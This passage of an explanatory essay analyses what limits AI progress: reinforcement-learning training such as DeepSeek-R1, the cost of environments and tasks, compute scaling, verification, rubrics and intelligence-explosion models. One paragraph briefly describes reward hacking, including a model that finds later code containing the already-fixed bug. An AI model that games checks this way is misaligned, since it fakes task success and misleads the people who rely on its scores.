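The best-documented example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes how DeepSeek started from the pretrained V3 model and first made a version called R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned from simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer and a fixed layout, without any written-out reasoning to copy.

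R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 reached 79.8%, according to Nature Asia. Guo and colleagues list about 80,000 questions with checkable answers in maths, programming, science and logic, a tiny supply by the standards of pretraining.

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added some human guidance to make R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. The model then wrote many answers, and the team kept the best ones for more fine-tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, puts this dataset at about 800,000 examples, including some on tasks other than reasoning. In the last round of reinforcement learning,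 DeepSeek also used preference rewards to make the model helpful and harmless.

*DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for \$294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that this training used \$294,000 of computing on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. At \$2 per chip-hour, that is about 12 days on the whole cluster. The figure excludes V3, whose pretraining Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts at about \$5.3 million. Going from V3 to R1 therefore cost less than 6% as much as pretraining V3.

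A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. But R1 improved little at software engineering, where a task may involve a whole codebase and slow tests. Developers have since filled that gap by training models on more elaborate tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub. Labs now also train models to fill in spreadsheets, file expense reports and update customer records.

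Kourabi and Patel also claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI's models improved for 18 months without a larger pretraining run, so a shortage of web text is very unlikely to have held them back during that time.

### What people still have to make

An RL environment gives the model a place to act, such as a copy of a shopping site or a folder of code. A task adds a goal and an automatic score. In one example from Barber and Denain, the model searches a copy of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The scoring program only has to compare the model's pick with the correct listing. An environment of this kind can support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments often contain just one.

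| Item | Reported price | What \$1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | \$20,000 | 50 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 | 3 |
| Ordinary task | \$200 to \$2,000 | 500 to 5,000 |
| Very complex software task (rare) | \$20,000 | 50 |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel. At \$20,000 each, they cost several million dollars in total. Buyers who want a product to themselves pay four or five times as much.

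Estimates of total spending disagree widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year. Wing invests in this industry, so it has little reason to understate the market, and discussed spending is weaker evidence than actual spending. Even the larger figure is modest next to the roughly \$19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026.

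Training a model on a task may cost more in compute than the task itself costs. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. At \$15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4's output, that costs \$480, or \$2,400 if the lab uses the task in five training runs. They conclude that saving money on tasks is foolish, because a bad task wastes all that compute. They run Mechanize, which sells such tasks, and the \$15 is a retail price that presumably includes a profit. They also predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but the price range that Barber and Denain heard some months later was mostly below that.

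On those figures, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million ordinary tasks, and training on all of them would take \$1.2 to \$12 billion of compute. Money for tasks is therefore unlikely to run out first. Barber and Denain's interviewees were more worried about quality. They said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise, and that some contractors quietly use a language model to do their work. One founder said his company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce good tasks.

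The most common flaw is a check that the model can pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking when the model does it. In one coding environment, the model could look up later versions of the project, where programmers had already fixed the bug it was meant to fix. Unit tests are more reliable than reward models, but they have gaps like this too.

The number of tasks a lab needs also depends on their length. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the length of a model's attempts grows about fivefold a year. Training compute grows at about the same rate. If both trends held and the number of attempts per task stayed the same, longer attempts would use up each year's extra compute, and the lab would need no more tasks than the year before. But the tasks would have to be harder, and harder tasks take people longer to write and check.

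### How far models build the tasks themselves

Much of the work of creating coding tasks is already automatic. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks. The pipeline starts with 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to projects on GitHub and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model reads each project's files and works out how to install it. The software then runs the tests and keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes.

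Another method, SWE-smith, doesn't need a recorded bug. A model adds a bug to a working project, and the task is valid if the bug makes an existing test fail. This works because breaking a program is much easier than repairing it, so a model can create problems that it cannot yet solve reliably. However, people wrote the original programs and tests. Good private code has become valuable enough that Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups to get it.

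AI has had more mixed results building training environments outside code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. In late 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* suggested that a developer might soon do better to have GPT-6 Astra build a slide-making environment than to buy an outdated one from a vendor. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning will scale more slowly if people have to build most environments by hand, and more easily if models or simple programs can build them. Models and programs can already build close to most of the environments needed for code, but those for professional work still seem to depend more on human labour.

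### How much performance more compute buys

More tasks help only if training on them improves a model enough to justify the compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the gains are small for the compute used. He used two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale that covers about a 100-fold increase. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o3 fits this pattern, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

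A model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining it gets a correction at every token, but an attempt of 100,000 tokens may receive only a single pass or fail. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

Early on, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total compute used for training. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord reads an unlabelled chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. From there, another 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years if compute grew fivefold a year, and about 27 years if it grew 1.4-fold.

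Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts have few points, and better methods can change the slope. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, doubling the slope reduces the required increase in compute to its square root, from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Epoch AI cites one experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

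Epoch AI also thinks the cost of longer thinking is temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total bill was a third as high. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

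The newer method comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on training runs. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. With $B = 1$, a run goes from 9% to 91% of the possible gain as compute rises from a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ to ten times that amount. The next tenfold increase adds only 8% of it. Most changes to the method affected how fast a run approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself.

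As Ord notes, his straight lines are probably the middle stretch of such a curve. The curve also explains why a lab has to keep supplying harder problems, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

A lab can at least reuse the problems it has. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. Larger models learned more from each problem. When problems were scarce, repeating good ones worked well, and the final score depended mainly on the number of training steps. The reward models in the previous section, by contrast, gained nothing from four passes over the same comparisons. The difference is probably that a model writes new attempts each time it tries a maths problem, so it gets new training data even when the problem is repeated.

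Most evidence from 2026 comes from finished models and is hard to interpret. ChinaTalk attributes all of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 to further training on the same pretrained model. It also reports that Mistral Large 4 made its major gains through reinforcement learning, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from fine-tuning on examples. The returns have clearly not vanished, but nobody outside the labs can say how much compute the latest gains took.

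### Does the method create abilities or draw them out?

R1-Zero could learn from 80,000 questions because V3 had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining. If they are right, the gains from reinforcement learning will run out unless pretraining keeps supplying new skills, so a shortage of good text would matter again.

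A common way to test this is to give models many tries. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has a chance of

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose the pretrained model succeeds 1% of the time and the trained model 60% of the time. With one try each, reinforcement learning seems to have created a skill. With 256 tries, the pretrained model succeeds with a probability of 92%, so the skill was there already.

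Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this test on maths, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few tries. With enough tries, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them. Training had apparently concentrated the models on approaches that usually worked, so they missed some rarer ones that they would otherwise have found occasionally.

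A team at Nvidia got a different result in *ProRL* (2025). It trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as maths and code. The team also worked to keep the model's attempts varied. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, which suggests that shorter training on familiar maths had been a poor test.

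Neither team could inspect everything its models had read in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this limitation by training models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning produced real gains, even when the original and trained models each had 128 tries, but only on problems just beyond what the model could already do. A skill carried over to a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can combine and extend skills, but only if pretraining has supplied some of the basics.

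The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a pretrained model gets each step of a ten-step job right 1% of the time, its chance of finishing the job is one in $10^{20}$, too low for any feasible number of tries to succeed. If training raises each step to 90%, the chance becomes 35%. The model could already get each step right occasionally, but for practical purposes its ability to do the whole job is new.

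### Tasks without a quick check

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scores, so the time that each check takes decides where it works.

| Kind of task | How to check an answer | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests, maths with a known answer | Run the program or compare the result | Seconds to minutes |
| Formal proof | Let proof-checking software go through each step | Seconds to minutes |
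| Laboratory work | Carry out the experiment | Days to months |
| Business or political strategy | Wait for the outcome, with no second try | Years, if ever |
| Essay or design | Ask people, who may disagree | Minutes to hours |

Suppose a lab has 20,000 tasks and makes 64 attempts at each, which requires 1.28 million checks. Kourabi and Patel report that some developers can run more than 10,000 coding environments at once. With 10,000 running and each test taking a minute, the checks would take about two hours. If each check were instead a week-long experiment, and the lab could run 1,000 at once, the checks would take about 25 years. More chips would not shorten that wait. Business strategy is even harder to check, because nobody can restart a company from the same point 64 times to compare plans, and one good or bad outcome may be luck.

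Some tasks can move up the table if their answers are written in a form a computer can check. Checking an ordinary written proof takes an expert's time, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of maths manuscripts that OpenAI generated in 2026, many of them with Lean proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Genewein and colleagues also expect that models may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by training on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. For laboratory work, that depends on simulations accurate enough that a model can't score well by exploiting their errors.

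For tasks with no objective test, developers use marking guides called rubrics. A rubric for advising a tenant about a withheld deposit might give three points for naming the legal deadline, two for asking about an inventory and one for not promising a result. A second model checks the answer against each item and adds up the points. This replaces one difficult judgement with several easier ones. Developers can also use the same rubric to score any number of answers, while a human comparison covers only two.

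Experts write most of these guides. Data vendors may hire management consultants and professional designers to write the ones for slide decks, according to ChinaTalk. Kourabi and Patel know of a few companies trying to have models write the guides and see considerable promise in this, but they found that labs were still mainly buying human work.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared such guides with a simpler method in which the judging model gives each answer one overall grade. Training with guides raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by up to about 30% relative to the simpler method. A model scores HealthBench answers using guides that doctors wrote. The result therefore shows that the trained model got better at meeting written criteria, but not whether patients would be better off. A model trained hard against any guide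 will also neglect whatever the guide's author forgot to include.

### Whether the skills transfer

Marking guides would matter less if models that learned to reason about maths and code also became better at law or management. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in maths had improved little in other areas. When the team trained one 14-billion-parameter model on maths alone, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other areas, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions often damaged it. But many of those areas, such as science questions and coding, also have checkable answers, so the study provides little evidence about work that only an expert can judge.

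GDPval, an OpenAI test, comes closer to that kind of work. It contains over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts choose between the model's work and a professional's. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time. This result can't be credited to transfer alone, because labs also train their models directly on spreadsheets, presentations and other office work.

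Labs' purchases suggest that they don't expect skills learned on one kind of task to transfer fully to others. They pay for a copy of PowerPoint and a designer's marking guide, which they wouldn't need if practice on code were enough to make a model good at slide decks. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and a researcher told them that tasks work best when they share skills with one another. A lab may therefore be able to cover a whole occupation with a limited number of well-chosen tasks, but it will probably still need some from each occupation.

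## Which limit comes first under different assumptions

The 20-to-1 rule puts text and compute on one scale, because it matches every stock of text with a training run of a certain size. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens goes with a run of $2.7\times10^{28}$ FLOP. Compute rises with the square of the text, so a stock $k$ times larger supports a run of

$$C_{\text{text}} = 2.7\times10^{28}\,k^2\ \text{FLOP}.$$

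A lab can raise $k$ by finding more text or by learning more from the text it has.

The other side of the comparison is the compute that labs will have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, expects existing growth rates to produce training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, or $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, and finds that chip production could support them. Epoch AI's 2024 study has the same figure and is probably its source, so the agreement adds little. After 2030, suppose that budgets stay flat and compute grows only because chips improve. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. The largest run then catches up with the text in the year

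$$t = 2030 + \frac{\ln(0.135\,k^2)}{\ln 1.5}$$

for any $k$ above 2.7. Smaller stocks run short before 2030.

The table adds three paths for compute. The dates come from this simple calculation, not a published forecast. The two slower paths start from a run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028.

| Usable stock | Run it supports (FLOP) | Compute grows 4 times a year after 2030 | 1.5 times after 2030 | 1.4 times after 2028 | 1.2 times after 2028 |
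|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion tokens | $2.7\times10^{28}$ | About 2028 | About 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 3 times larger | $2.4\times10^{29}$ | 2030 | 2030 to 2031 | About 2033 | About 2037 |
| 10 times larger | $2.7\times10^{30}$ | About 2032 | About 2036 | About 2040 | After 2046 |
| 30 times larger | $2.4\times10^{31}$ | About 2033 | About 2042 | About 2046 | After 2046 |
| Stock needed for compute to stay the limit until 2046 | | 180,000 times larger | 70 times larger | 28 times larger | 7 times larger |

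The threefold row has the best support, since experiments have made a fixed stock of text worth two to four times as much, beyond the gain from repeating it. A tenfold gain would require Q Labs' own figure, which comes from a dataset of 100 million tokens, to hold for datasets of trillions. A seventyfold gain would bring the stock to 21,000 trillion tokens, just above the top of Epoch AI's range for all kinds of data in 2030, most of it video.

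Without any such gain, compute could hardly remain the limit until 2046. Colossus 2 could already train a model with about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP, and the base stock supports a run only 5.4 times larger. The largest runs would stay below that size for two decades only if they grew by less than 9% a year.

The later dates are much less certain than the earlier ones. A twofold error in compute moves a date by six months if compute grows fourfold a year, but by 20 months if it grows 1.5-fold. In the 1.5 column, a lab that spends half its training compute on reinforcement learning would reach the tenfold stock in 2038 instead of 2036, while one that overtrains fivefold would reach it in 2032. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 125-fold growth by 2030, a lower figure than the one in its technical supplement. Counted from Grok 4, that is about $6\times10^{28}$ FLOP, and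 starting from there would delay every later date in the 1.5 column by about three years.

The table also treats the stock of text as fixed. A stock that grows 10% a year supports 21% more compute each year, because the compute it can support rises with the square of its size. If text grew that fast after 2030, the tenfold stock would last until about 2042 in the 1.5 column. In the last column, where compute grows only 20% a year, the stock would never run out, provided that it was still large enough when the slowdown began.

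### How much a lab loses after the crossing

After the crossing, a lab can keep progressing for a while by training larger models on the same text. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, it takes 5.7 years to grow tenfold. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the lab is then less than a year behind where it would be with unlimited text. After 11.4 years, when compute has grown a hundredfold, it is three and a half years behind.

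In the threefold row, text runs short around 2030, but the shortage does little to slow progress until the second half of the 2030s. The slowdown may come sooner, because the formula probably understates how much a shortage of text hurts large models.

### When one input can stand in for another

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs, compute $K$ and data $D$, with equal weights, it is

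$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 D^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

$Y$ stands for progress, and the elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements, like flour and eggs in a cake, when it is below 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{KD}$.

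Suppose that both inputs start at 1, and a lab then raises its compute 100-fold without getting any new data.

| $\sigma$ | Output after the rise in compute | Gain from doubling compute again | Gain from doubling data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 89% | 8% |
| 1 | 10 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.5% | 98% |

Only the last row has a binding constraint. No number of extra chips would raise that lab's output above 2, while doubling its data would almost double its output. In the first row, data are just as scarce relative to compute, but the lab should keep buying chips.

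Pretraining lies between the last two rows. The part of the Chinchilla loss that training can remove has the same form as the CES function, with model size and text as the two inputs. If both exponents are 0.35, the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1+0.35) \approx 0.74$. More parameters can partly make up for missing text, but only up to a limit, so the shortage sets in gradually.

How well compute can substitute for other inputs varies by training stage. It can replace new maths problems fairly well for a while, but new human comparisons only up to a point. A lab can therefore be short of both chips for pretraining and good tasks for reinforcement learning at the same time.

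### Why human feedback has no date in the table

Human feedback is missing from the scenario table because there is no fixed stock of it to use up. Its supply can grow with AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which helps pay for data that improve the models further. They think spending could increase the supply of data for the later training stages more easily than that of good web text.

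Feedback limits the range of skills that a lab can train. If a skill requires 500 tasks at \$2,000 each, near the top of the ordinary price range, the tasks cost \$1 million, so a lab with \$1 billion a year could add 1,000 skills annually. Money and management determine how fast a lab can add skills that experts can judge or software can check. If a reliable check takes years, extra money helps very little. A lab could reach the feedback limit in 2027 for one skill and never reach it for another.

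Progress would then be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value across the economy. AI can speed up AI research even if only the narrow ones improve. Software and mathematics could therefore advance quickly while work that is harder to check lagged behind. A forecast of AI progress would need a separate date for each kind of work, and a shortage of human feedback would mostly affect the later date.

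### Researchers as an input

The number of researchers also limits progress, because researchers decide which experiments to run and turn the results into better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and that around a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. Such growth can't last for long, since a lab with 1,000 employees that doubled its staff every year would have about a billion after 20 years.

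Headcount is a poor measure of research ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research needs skills that adding more people cannot replace, a lab may be short of good researchers however many people it employs.

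How well chips and researchers can replace each other is largely unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between them from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

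But researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and the best models have grown much larger. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more large experiments.

There is too little data to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, so the second estimate depends on how headcount varied. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

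If the second result is closer to the truth, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress both directly and by delaying the discovery of better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated the effect on the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. They assumed that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, in which case halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

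The paper applies this assumption to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than otherwise. These delays are probably near the upper end of the plausible range, because the assumption rules out human or AI researchers making up for missing chips.

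In their test of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues also suspected that the largest Llama 3.1 model had slightly too little text for its size. Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, and the time horizon rose more slowly towards the largest. After the researchers corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, a single straight-line relationship explained 95% of the remaining variation across models and tests, up from 91%. The evidence comes from only two model families, but it suggests that a shortage of text affects practical ability as well as prediction error.

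### What researchers expect to run short

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and other organisations what might hold back the automation of AI research. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

That is weak evidence that compute will limit AI for the next two decades. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and were about automating research, where web text matters less than it does in pretraining. The counts show how many people raised a limit, not how they ranked it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and one author sorted their answers into themes.

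A researcher at a frontier lab saw no necessary limit other than perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Another expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could judge their own answers reliably. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought the ideas would be harder to automate. Two of them argued that models can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is judging which are worth testing. If so, human judgement about research would be the scarce input, and a lab can't get much of it from ordinary preference data.

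### Could AI researchers remove the limits?

If AI can do the research, a shortage of people matters less. Progress might speed up without more chips or staff, as each better model helps produce the next. That acceleration would make most of the dates above useless, because algorithms could change faster than compute or text.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They assume that both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency. From past models, they estimate that raising efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each additional point makes research at least

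$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 15\%$$

more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey by Anthropic, its engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$ per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but that the effect is growing.

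The gap between the 9% gain and the 15% threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at 10 times a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the reported gain already exceeds. If productivity only doubled, the current gain would be about 4% rather than 9%. The threshold could also be higher, because a good part of algorithmic progress may depend on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that finds pretraining efficiency improving 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times in small models. If holding training compute fixed halved algorithmic progress, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

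Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency, which such a single number combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Research needs many kinds of task, which are poor substitutes for each other (the assumed elasticity of substitution is 0.61). If AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited numbers of AI researchers would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times the output of people alone, but the lab would need enough computing power to approach it.

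An acceleration therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits its speed. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above the 1 needed for an acceleration, but their ranges extend well below it. The acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. However, the simulations leave out the compute needed for training and experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues and Whitfill and Wu see as a serious obstacle. The 49% is best read as the chance of an acceleration if neither training compute nor experiment compute prevents it.

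### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

Forethought argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it. It considers web text the smallest problem, because the acceleration doesn't need an exponentially growing supply of it. Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment.

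Better data are harder to get once models surpass human experts. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when AI passes the "human-quality ceiling", the best quality that people can supply. Later steps would all be harder than they would have been with human examples, but by roughly the same amount, so each could still take less time than the one before.

The weakest step is the claim that the handicap stays the same. Suppose three generations of AI would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If a constant handicap makes each take 50% longer, they need 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. If the handicap instead multiplies development time by 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4, each generation takes about 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate.

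Human feedback might become a tighter limit, at least outside maths and code, because someone or something has to tell better data from worse, and people can do less of this as models move further beyond them. Genewein and colleagues list this "evaluation problem" among the obstacles to superhuman AI. Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. That holds for a program with tests, but is less clear for a judgement about which research direction will produce results in several years.

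The other obstacle Forethought describes is a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, partly from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, since current models need many varied examples to learn a new idea. AI could therefore match human researchers on the old methods and then fall behind them on the new ones it had invented.

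Forethought thinks labs can offset this tax by generating large amounts of training material about each new method, or by making models learn from fewer examples. The tax would disappear once models learned as efficiently as people, but that requires a very large improvement in sample efficiency, and Forethought finds it unclear how much sample efficiency has improved so far. The gains shown in experiments are tiny compared with the gap in sample efficiency between models and children, and nobody has shown that this gap will close by the time AI research depends on it. Models would also have to do much of the work of removing the tax while still weakened by it.

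Neither objection shows that the acceleration would fail. A lab could wait to adopt a new method until it had enough training material for it, and familiar methods may still have much room for improvement. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time the acceleration takes, but this is a judgement rather than a modelled result. Forethought also concedes that algorithms which work only in ever larger training runs could plausibly block the acceleration, and classes this as a compute bottleneck.

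Data would matter again once AI had to learn ordinary jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That might be enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but today's models would need far more. Many companies would refuse to share records of how they work, since competitors could then use the resulting AI. Forethought expects exclusive contracts to overcome most of this reluctance in competitive industries, because a company that refused would fall behind its rivals.

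### Limits that are none of the three

More chips and data may also yield less over time because the easy discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI systems that do research could offset this, since a lab can run 18 times as many copies far sooner than it could train that many people. But they would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make new hardware.

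Societies can also choose to slow AI progress. Genewein and colleagues list accidents, misuse, military use and public opposition as possible reasons for a deliberate slowdown, and commercial and international competition as forces against it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects cancelled over three years were worth \$85 billion. That is small compared with investment of nearly \$1 trillion a year, but opposition could spread.

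A pause would change both the timing and the order of the limits. If every lab stopped enlarging its training runs for two years, each subsequent date in the scenario table would be delayed by about two years. Meanwhile, people would keep writing, and researchers would keep looking for ways to learn more from the same text. A rule that restricted only certain uses, such as training on customers' records, would not slow compute growth, but it would worsen the shortage of data for the skills that depend on them.
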